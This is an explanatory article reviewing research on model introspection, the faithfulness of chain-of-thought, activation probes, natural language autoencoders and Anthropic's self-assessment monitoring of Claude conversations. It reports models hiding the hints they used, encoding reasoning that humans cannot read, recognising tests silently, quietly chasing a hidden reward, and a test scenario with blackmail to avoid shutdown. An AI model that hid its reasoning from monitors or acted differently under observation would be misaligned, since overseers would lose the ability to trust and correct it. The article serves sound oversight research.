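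How often models report an injection depends heavily on training and prompting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), suppressing an activation pattern linked to refusals raised the detection rate of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied injections even when its activations contained clear signs of them. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

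A model that says it notices nothing may therefore have learned to deny having internal states. Lindsey likewise found that Claude variants with less training to refuse sometimes detected more, although some also gave many false alarms.

### Which results survive the controls

Singh and colleagues repeated several experiments with controls for simpler explanations. In one of these experiments, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label others. The model did well, which suggested that it was consulting its own activations, but a simple classifier that received only the input, before the model had processed it, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving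 the more common label.

They found the same weakness in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that test, a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower's city outside France, and the model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each version. A classifier that saw only the two competing names chose the correct label out of three 48 to 57% of the time, compared with 42 to 54% for the models themselves. The names alone contained enough information to match the models' accuracy, so neither experiment demonstrates privileged access.

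Concept injection passes this test because the input stays the same. To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with something, such as sushi. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. Adding a third answer, for manipulation through the text, didn't solve the problem. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

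A model that reports something odd after such a prompt is partly right, because the prompt does put it in an unusual state, but it can't reliably tell where the oddity came from. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude in the same way because outsiders have no access to its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a word injected into their activations for that sentence. This shows some ability to separate text from injected activations, though he didn't include a prompt that pushed the model towards the same word.

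Even correctly detecting a change to its own activations may require very little of a model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed models nine sentences, altered the activations for one of them and asked which it was. They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence. Early in the training of a model called OLMo 3, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of its basic training, the model reached 89.6%. The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights.

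An injection evidently leaves a mark that a very simple program can find. A model could learn to report this mark without being able to inspect anything else about its own processing. The model's score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the injection a few layers later, so a single test could make the same model look either good or very poor at detecting injections.

Researchers also disagree about whether models identify what was planted or only detect that something was. Lederman and Mahowald, whose work Singh and colleagues discuss, argue that models notice a disturbance but often guess a common word. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that, with nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which one they had planted. Perfect identification would take 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely, so the answers carried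 at most about a third of the information needed.

Of the positive results, those of Binder and Plunkett hold up best against the controls, because guessing from the input can't easily explain them. The injection results are also evidence that models can sometimes report a disturbance that doesn't appear in the transcript. None of these experiments establishes that a model monitors its own reasoning.

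### A button that resets nothing

Planted words are rare outside laboratories, and an operator is more likely to see a model write that it is stuck, uncertain or making progress. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such statements depend on the model's situation or only on the words around it. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With every action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

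In half of the main experiment's runs, the models could use a tool described as clearing their internal caches and returning them to a neutral state. The tool did neither, and no run succeeded, but the models' ratings still fell by 1.17 points on average after they used it. The other runs offered a tool for checking the system's status, which produced smaller drops, and none for Claude.

Szeider then kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral. Ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description seems to account for most of the effect. In two of the four models, the effect remained even when the instructions said that such language was cosmetic and that ratings should reflect only progress on the task.

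Models were instructed in the tool's description to use it when they noticed strain, so some of the drop may have occurred because they used it when ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. That wouldn't explain why ratings also stayed lower over whole sessions with the soothing tool than with the neutral one.

Szeider held the task fixed, but the models' activations still changed, as they do whenever a model reads new text. The description might have altered some internal state that the models then reported correctly. Either way, an operator can't use the rating to judge whether the work is going well. In a chat, the user writes much of the surrounding text, which could presumably shift a model's reports in the same way.

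### Training a model to explain itself

If models are poor at explaining themselves, perhaps they can be trained to do it better. But the training may also change the behaviour they are learning to explain, so a model could end up accurately describing how it behaved before the training rather than how it behaves now.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked how its answer would change without the hint. They checked the explanation by running the question again without the hint. Without special training, the model's explanations were right only 14 to 18% of the time across this task and two others, one on moral judgements and one on refusals.

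The researchers collected correct explanations of the original model's behaviour and used them throughout training, without updating them. The training tried to reduce

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in ordinary behaviour,

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. With λ = 1, behaviour still shifted somewhat, and some of the explanations in the training data no longer fitted. Surprisingly, the model's explanations followed its new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. With λ = 0, behaviour drifted further and the advantage disappeared.

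To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained model itself. Changes to the trained model's activations that altered its answers also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that explaining and answering had come to share some of the same mechanisms.

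The effect also extended to behaviour the model learned from other training material. Guo and colleagues added invented nonsense questions to the training, with answers but no explanations. The model then explained its answers to those questions correctly 90.5% of the time. Its explanations also reflected changes in its behaviour caused by more realistic material, including warm, empathetic dialogues that make models more inclined to agree with users.

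This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to ask a model about its refusals, but the conditions were narrow. Each model learned a single task, and the other training took place alongside the explanation training. An operator who trains a model to explain itself and updates it six months later would need to test it again. The question always named the possible cause, so a model that can report whether a particular hint mattered may still fail to mention a cause that the question doesn't name.

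A model can also describe an internal signal correctly without drawing on that signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by changing signals during training. Its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such training.

### What to do with the model's answer

In the balcony case, how far the reviewer can trust the model depends on what it says about itself:

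| What the model might say | Closest evidence | How far it supports the statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Something unusual is affecting my processing." | Lindsey; Singh and colleagues | Sometimes right about a disturbance, unreliable about its source |
| "I give a lot of weight to a person's wish for no contact." | Plunkett and colleagues | Moderately accurate for trained preferences in simple choices |
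| "Without the blocked number, I would have answered." | Guo and colleagues | Fairly accurate after special training, poor without it |
| "I refused because of the blocked number." | No direct test in an ordinary chat | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| "I was uneasy about this request." | Szeider | Weak, since similar ratings changed with the wording of a tool |

The third statement is more useful than the fourth, because it makes a prediction that the reviewer can test.

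A model's reports about itself can be useful even when they are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 missed about 80% of the planted words but gave no false alarms in 100 trials. If half of all trials contain a planted word, the model's report of one is strong evidence that it is there, while a denial only lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%. Averaging the two kinds of answer into one accuracy score would hide this difference.

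An explanation can save work even when it is only a guess. Suppose 40 remarks in the conversation might have caused the refusal. Deleting each in turn and generating 50 replies for each deletion would take 2,000 replies. Testing only the remark the model names takes 50, plus 50 from the unaltered conversation for comparison. If refusals are much rarer without that remark, the reviewer has found a cause, whether the model introspected or guessed.

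## Do written reasoning and activations reveal more?

When a reviewer asks the model why it refused to locate the balcony, the model writes its explanation after the refusal. The log may also contain the chain of thought it wrote before refusing. A line there such as "She has blocked his number, so I shouldn't help him find her" is better evidence than a later explanation, because the refusal could have depended on it. But the model might have refused even if it had written something else on that line, and it might have left out something that mattered more.

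### A planted hint

To measure how often reasoning leaves out a cause, experimenters need to know the cause in advance. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted one themselves by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
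2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, Young counts the hint as the cause.
4. Another language model, acting as judge, reads the reasoning and decides whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers.

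According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young found an overall rate of 69.7% across 10,276 switched answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size only weakly predicted them.

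This doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 took part in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The method of judging matters a great deal, as his comparison of two methods shows:

| Hint | Single judge | Keyword search, then three judges |
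|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any phrase such as "the professor said" as an acknowledgement. A model could write that a professor favours C, say it will solve the problem independently, and then give a bad argument for C. The search would count this as faithful, but a judge might not. Even a bare mention of the hint gives a reviewer a useful lead, though it doesn't show that the answer depended on the hint.

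Young also ran each version of a question only once, so a few of the switches may have happened by chance. In those cases, the reasoning would have had no influence to acknowledge, so the true rates of acknowledgment may be slightly higher.

Models least often acknowledged the hints that most resemble ordinary conversation. A user who writes "but you agreed with me yesterday" applies much the same pressure as the first hint in the table. Models acknowledged stolen answer keys and grading tricks more often, which is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for rule-breaking.

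A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but his prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some answers may have omitted the hint for brevity. Either way, an operator that stores only the final replies loses most of this evidence.

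### Useful without being complete

A monitor doesn't need a full account of the model's computation. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning can remain highly informative even when it is unfaithful. If the chain of thought in the third turn of the invented chat had included "he wants to know where she lives now", a monitor could have acted on that line, even if the reply also depended on other things. Instead, the model described locating photographs as a common hobby, which would have given the monitor nothing to act on.

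The case for monitoring written reasoning is strongest when the model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim in its title. A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If a plan has too many steps for one pass through those layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a monitor can read them.

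Copying an answer from a hint requires no written steps. Low rates on the hint test are therefore weak evidence of how much a monitor would miss when an agent plans a long attack on a computer network. Many harmful chat replies are more like the hint test. For example, a model can list ways to locate a photograph without writing out any steps. Written steps also help only if the monitor can understand them. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded reasoning in text that human readers could not interpret.

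Researchers use *monitorability* for how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from what it can observe, such as the reasoning. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed three types of test, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes:

- In an *intervention* test, the researchers change the input or the environment, and the monitor looks for evidence that the change influenced the model.
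- In a *process* test, the model gives a correct answer, and the monitor looks for evidence of a valid route to it.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor looks for behaviour that the researchers have labelled independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

They also compare monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. This matters because a monitor that catches an agent deleting a test may have needed only the list of commands.

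Intervention tests need careful scoring, because the model might have given the same answer without the planted hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from MonitorBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues:

score = share of successful hinted runs that the monitor flags ÷ smallest share of those successes that the hint must have caused, with a maximum of 1.

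Suppose a model passes a task in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of the 80 successes, or 75%. If the monitor flags 45 of the 80, about 56%, its score is 0.56 ÷ 0.75 = 0.75. But flagging all 80 gives the maximum score of 1, the same as flagging exactly the right 60. The score therefore means little without a false-positive rate.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that worked on one model's reasoning may not work as well on the next, so operators need to test it again with each release.

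### Putting activations into words

Activations may contain information that the model never writes down, but a probe can test only for what its builders chose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to get open-ended descriptions instead. An *autoencoder* is a program trained to compress data and then rebuild the original from the compressed form. In Anthropic's version, the compressed form is a few short passages of English.

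The system consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activations at one token, h, and writes a description, z. The *reconstructor* sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces

error = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt numbers. The researchers report the quality of the result as

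reconstruction score = 1 − error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations.

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and rebuilding from the description gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations where it expects a word. The researchers therefore began training with summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each token. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer more when the reconstructor came closer to the original activations. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. Anthropic reports that the early descriptions are not very informative but become more so as the reconstruction improves.

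A description can score well without being readable or true, so the researchers had to check both separately. The two models could have developed a private code in which ordinary words carried hidden meanings, so the researchers shuffled the passages, reworded them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the plain meaning of the text.

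The descriptions did less well when the researchers checked them against the text the model had been reading. They contained false claims at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. For example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that a passage about Korean historical records never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

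Even so, the descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian, as if it were the user's native language, long before any appeared in the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers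 more often. The experiment is fragile because the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that the reconstruction score tests the wrong thing, because a description can contain enough information to identify a set of activations and still be wrong about what they do.

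Suppose the verbalizer described the model's state just before the balcony refusal as "a blocked phone number; the model is deciding to protect the woman". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activations from the words before the semicolon alone. Replacing the rest with "the model is checking whether the man is lying" would change the score only to the extent that it changed the rebuilt activations. A false explanation that produced nearly the same activations would score nearly as well as a true one.

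An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. Deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But among false claims, deleting one on a related subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the activations, and that true claims do well because they are usually close. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

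Anthropic's researchers already treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. But other evidence is hardest to get for hidden motives, where such a tool would be most useful. One example is whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting this belief in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the belief in writing. When they made the test prompts more realistic, such descriptions generally became rarer or stayed about as common.

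Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might only represent artificial wording or the format of a test, which would change in the same way. In one of Anthropic's results, two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This shows that the topic of a conversation can look like the model's belief that it is being tested.

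They similarly object that the experiment with odd and even numbers shows that the altered activations affected the choice, but not that those activations were a belief about rewards. The causal link is probably enough for a reviewer who wants to know what produced one reply. The distinction matters when someone uses the description to predict how the model will behave elsewhere.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting what a description identifies separately from any claims in it about what the state does. They also propose testing a sample of those claims by changing the activations. This seems practical because the reconstructor can already turn an edited description into a change to the model.

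### The words a model is ready to use

Anthropic tried a more restricted readout in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Its *Jacobian lens* produces a ranked list of words rather than a written description. These are the words that the current activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change to the activations there would affect the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to get a grid of numbers, J. They then calculated

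word scores = W × J × h,

with some rescaling, where h is the activations and W is the model's own last step for turning activations into word scores. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say "orange" from the way one particular sentence uses it.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. In another test, the model chose a sport and was about to name soccer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

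Only a small part of the activations seems to support such reports. The researchers split the pattern for each concept into the part the lens could express, typically 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part made the new concept one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which introduces the work, compares this division to the one between thoughts people can describe and the processing that controls their breathing.

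If this is right, a model could use a lot of information that it can't readily report. In one small example from the study, the model continued a passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, but "adjective" didn't appear among the top words in the lens. It appeared only when the researchers asked the model which part of speech came next. A property can therefore shape a reply without showing up in the lens.

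Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear in the lens more often than not mentioning it did. A reviewer who found "address" there couldn't assume that the model was planning to reveal an address, since it might have been following an instruction not to.

The lens also works only for concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. However, in safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a staged scenario. Removing the activation patterns for those words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had not otherwise appeared. This is better evidence than the words alone because it shows that the patterns affected the model's behaviour.

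### Following a probe through the reasoning

An ordinary probe takes much less compute than either of these readouts, but a single score for a long chain of thought may hide changes along the way. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (May 2026) tracked a probe's score token by token to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. A second classifier then used features of the resulting curve, such as its trend, swings and last value.

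Scores from single tokens were too unstable for this, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore had the probe keep the highest value so far for each number in its internal summary. Although these values never decrease, the probability the probe computes from them can still fall.

The researchers tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the curve raised it by 0.217 on average. Where the ordinary probe already did well, there was little or nothing to gain. The measured gain also sometimes overstates the curve's benefit. One probe scored only 0.307 on an unfamiliar set of prompts, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693 without the curve. The curve raised the AUROC to 0.802, or to 0.933 after the researchers trained the second classifier on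 data from the new set.

In the same study, language models that read only the written reasoning predicted harmful replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.88, depending on the judge and the model under test. Activation probes trained on each model's own output scored 0.93 to 0.97. This comparison favours the probes because they also had the user's prompt and could learn, during training, the labelling patterns of the safety classifier that supplied the correct answers.

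Activations would be most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful, which happened in 3 to 12% of cases. In those cases, the ordinary probe and the curve each caught only about 40% of harmful replies at a false-positive rate of 5%. The curve did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

### From "represented" to "caused"

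Suppose a probe for "someone who wants no contact" scores 0.90 just before the model refuses to locate the balcony. This shows that the concept is present in the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey years of research that found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care about what its presence proves. A model that refuses every picture of a private home might still represent the woman's wishes because the man had described them.

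To show that the concept caused the refusal, a reviewer has to change it and see whether the refusals change. In the simplest intervention, v is the concept's direction in the activations, scaled to length 1, and the software removes whatever part of h points that way:

new h = h − (h · v) × v

The reviewer generates 50 replies under each of five conditions. The table shows invented results for two models that would look identical in the original log.

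| Change | Probe score | Refusals if the concept causes them | Refusals if the model refuses all private homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 46 | 46 |
| Remove the concept | 0.10 | 9 | 45 |
| Make an equally large random change | 0.89 | 45 | 46 |
| Delete the remark about the blocked number | 0.20 | 11 | 45 |
| Delete the remark but add the concept | 0.90 | 43 | 46 |

The random change shows whether any disturbance of that size would stop the refusals. Deleting the man's remark tests whether it mattered, but also changes everything else the model derived from it. In one model, adding back only the concept restores the refusals, so in that model the remark led to the concept, which led to the refusals.

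Replacing one concept with another can provide even stronger evidence, because researchers can predict the specific new answer. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern for Texas became active before Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a pattern for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a general disturbance to the model would be very unlikely to produce.

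If removing the concept had no effect, the reviewer still couldn't rule it out as a cause. The probe might have found a direction that is good for detection but that the model doesn't use. Later layers can also restore a concept that was removed from an earlier layer, so the test should cover several layers. A large effect can be misleading because a model that produces gibberish also stops refusing, so someone has to read the altered replies as well as count the refusals.

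### What works on real conversations

Of these methods, only probes have been tested on live chat traffic in published work, when Anthropic ran them as filters for a month. The results show how often the system flagged exchanges, not why the model replied as it did. For written reasoning, the closest evidence is Transluce's case of the coding agent that mentioned a removed test only in its reasoning. The hint tests all used exam questions.

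Probe curves have so far worked only on public datasets, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens experiments described here used prompts the researchers had prepared. Changing activations to establish a cause is also laboratory work. The balcony refusal test would take 250 replies and full access to the model, which might be reasonable for a disputed case but not for every flag.

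Natural language autoencoders are closer to real use. Anthropic has used them to examine models before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran them on stored chats from users who had allowed training on their data. The researchers looked only for signs that the model was treating the chat as a test, and found few. This shows the method can run on real conversations, but not that it can detect harm in them or explain a refusal.

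Describing a model's activations in text takes so much computation that live use is unlikely for now. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activations at every token of a 2,000-token reply would take a million. The researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens per transcript, which can miss a lot. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its written reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test more often than the sampled descriptions did. Even descriptions from tokens right beside those remarks didn't mention this possibility, so in this case reading the reasoning would have revealed more.

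## Can a model flag its own conversations?

Asking a model whether its conversation looks dangerous takes one short question, while finding out why it refused to locate the balcony could take hundreds of extra replies. According to Business Today, Anthropic asks that question on a large share of Claude's traffic worldwide, with every model since Claude Fable 5.

In the invented chat, the software would append its hidden instruction after the third turn, when Claude had just explained shop signs and shadows. A good self-assessment would call the conversation potentially harmful, identify the harm as stalking, and mark it as high priority for human review. It would also record that Claude did not refuse, and mention the blocked number in its closing sentence. Neither the man nor Claude in its fourth turn would see this assessment. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026),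 an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains that the software keeps the assessment out of the context for later replies. Claude therefore makes each assessment afresh from the conversation, so a mistaken "harmless" after the first turn can't influence the assessment after the third.

### Ten more tokens

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, the token's *key* and its *value*. The model reuses these lists for every later token, so the software keeps them in memory, in the *KV cache*. By the time Claude finishes a reply, the cache covers the whole conversation.

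Suppose a conversation is 10,000 tokens long. A separate classifier would have to read all of it, along with its own rules. Self-assessment might add only 30 tokens of instruction and 10 of output, which is 0.4% of the conversation's length. The actual reduction in computation is smaller than this suggests, because writing tokens one by one uses the hardware less efficiently than reading many at once. 凤凰网 reports a measured increase in computation of less than 2% on live traffic, with about 10 tokens of output.

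Ten tokens are too few for a verdict, a category, a priority and a full sentence. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says Claude marks a conversation as normal if it finds no sign of risk. Perhaps it writes the sentence only when it does find one.

The same report compares the 2% with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic system and up to 16% for OpenAI's safeguards. This comparison probably makes self-assessment look better than it should. If the 24% refers to Anthropic's old pair of input and output classifiers, then Anthropic's newer combination of a probe and a text classifier would add less than 1%, because it uses 3.5% as much compute as the pair. The newer system can also stop a reply.

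This saving is possible only if the model that wrote the reply also judges it, because no other model can use the numbers in its cache.

Self-assessment doesn't require introspection. The numbers a model caches are computed from the text, so a second copy of Claude that read the same conversation, including any written reasoning, would compute practically the same ones. The weak results on models' explanations of themselves therefore aren't evidence against its verdict on a conversation, which anyone can check against the transcript. Trainers can correct a wrong verdict this way, but a wrong explanation of a refusal is harder to correct because nobody has a list of the true causes.

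### A stronger model as teacher

Claude learned to write these assessments in two stages, according to 凤凰网. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first read the full safety rules and wrote model assessments for Claude to imitate. The training conversations included harmful requests, and training on every word of them could have taught Claude to write such material. The trainers therefore counted only errors in the assessment itself:

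loss = −sum over assessment tokens of log p(token | conversation, instruction, earlier assessment tokens)

The user's messages and Claude's ordinary reply contribute nothing to this sum, although Claude still has to read them to predict the assessment.

The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulated conversations. Claude earned rewards for a valid format, a correct verdict, the right category, the right subcategory, a correct note on whether it had refused, and a priority close to the teacher's. None of these rewards covered the closing sentence, so although Claude learned to imitate the teacher's reasons, apparently no reward depended on whether its own reasons were true.

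To see whether Claude had merely memorised the categories, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and then tested Claude on them. Performance hardly fell. 凤凰网 reports recall of 80% to more than 90% for fraud, and Prothom Alo reports 90% for the omitted threats in general. CRA-Net, the small network that combined signals across turns, did much worse and sometimes missed unfamiliar tactics altogether. But Claude had an advantage because it had already learned about fraud in its general training. The test shows that Claude can apply that training to an assessment, but not that it would detect a kind of harm that nobody has described yet.

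That general knowledge seems to matter a lot. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. A company with only a small chatbot might therefore gain very little from copying the method.

### 78% of what?

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with those of a stronger classifier that works from a written prompt. Claude caught 78% of the conversations this classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Claude's false-positive rate was 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier. Recall across all harmful conversations could be quite different, though some news reports present the 78% as that figure.

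Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them, along with 200 harmless ones. Claude agrees with 780 of those 1,000 flags.

| | Harmful conversations Claude catches among the classifier's flags | Harmful conversations only Claude catches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 580 | 0 | 58% |
| Best case | 780 | 200 | 98% |

In the worst case, Claude repeats all 200 of the classifier's false alarms and finds nothing the classifier missed. This is more plausible than it would be for two unrelated programs, because Claude learned from a stronger model that had been given the rules. If the classifier in the test resembles that stronger model, the 78% partly measures how well Claude imitates the stronger model.

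The false-positive rate has a similar problem. If the stronger classifier also determines which conversations are harmless, any harmful conversation that only Claude catches counts as a false alarm. There must be some, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They also used it to improve their other classifiers.

But even a few thousand discoveries would be far less than 1% of a large service's traffic. The figures for high-priority cases, 94% and 1%, match those of the hypothetical monitor at the beginning. When 100 conversations in a million were harmful, fewer than one in 100 of that monitor's flags was right. An operator can't have people review all of those flags.

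### From one flag to an account

Anthropic looks for accounts that collect many flags. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

Counting flags per account should help distinguish harmful accounts from harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, a harmless account with 200 conversations a day would get two false flags a day on average. If the errors were independent, it would reach ten flags on only about one day in 25,000. If Claude catches 78% of harmful conversations, an account with 20 harmful conversations among its 200 would average about 17 flags a day.

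Errors in real accounts are not independent, though. A security company whose staff study attacks might get dozens of false flags, all for the same reason. An administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction naming the system that such a customer is authorised to test. Claude then lets work on that system pass and still flags attacks on anything else. This avoids retraining the model, but it relies on Claude following the new instruction. Some specially trained classifiers in Martin and Roger's experiments kept applying the old rule after the researchers changed the question, so each exception needs to be tested separately.

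The largest known discovery involved a single customer using Claude through the API. In August 2026, self-assessment found more than 100,000 cases connected with child sexual abuse, Prothom Alo reports. Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports.

This is the best evidence so far that the method is useful outside a test. It is weaker evidence that the method can catch subtle misuse, because the account had so many violations that even a monitor that caught one in ten would have produced 10,000 flags, and grouping them would still have exposed the account. Because the assessment covers harm in general, it can also find misuse for which nobody has yet built a dedicated detector.

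A second case involved fewer conversations but a more complicated crime. In September, the flags led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to write automation scripts for a romance and investment fraud, in which the scammer spends weeks winning the victim's trust before asking for money. A scammer's messaging script looks much like ordinary marketing software, so a monitor needs the surrounding conversation to tell the two apart.

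### Why it doesn't block replies

Self-assessment would be a weak safeguard. Prothom Alo reports on an internal Anthropic test in which cyberattacks succeeded 79% of the time with no safeguard and 54% of the time when only the model's self-assessment could block replies. A separate real-time classifier reduced the rate to 25%.

Blocking a conversation gives attackers immediate feedback, so they can keep trying until something works. 凤凰网 gives this as the reason for using self-assessment only in the background, where attackers can't tell that they have been flagged.

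If the model flags a conversation silently, the attacker still gets the answer. A flag on the first evening may be early enough for a fraud that runs for weeks, but it would be too late for someone who needs one dangerous answer and then closes the account.

The test also doesn't show how well the silent version works against skilled attackers, because it measured successful attacks rather than flags. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss misuse when people try to get around its safeguards.

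### The conversations that matter most

A monitor is most useful when the chatbot has given a harmful answer. If Claude refuses to help a stalker and the monitor misses the conversation, the operator learns less about a dangerous user, but the stalker still doesn't get the advice. The overall agreement rate combines conversations where the chatbot gave a harmful answer with those where it refused.

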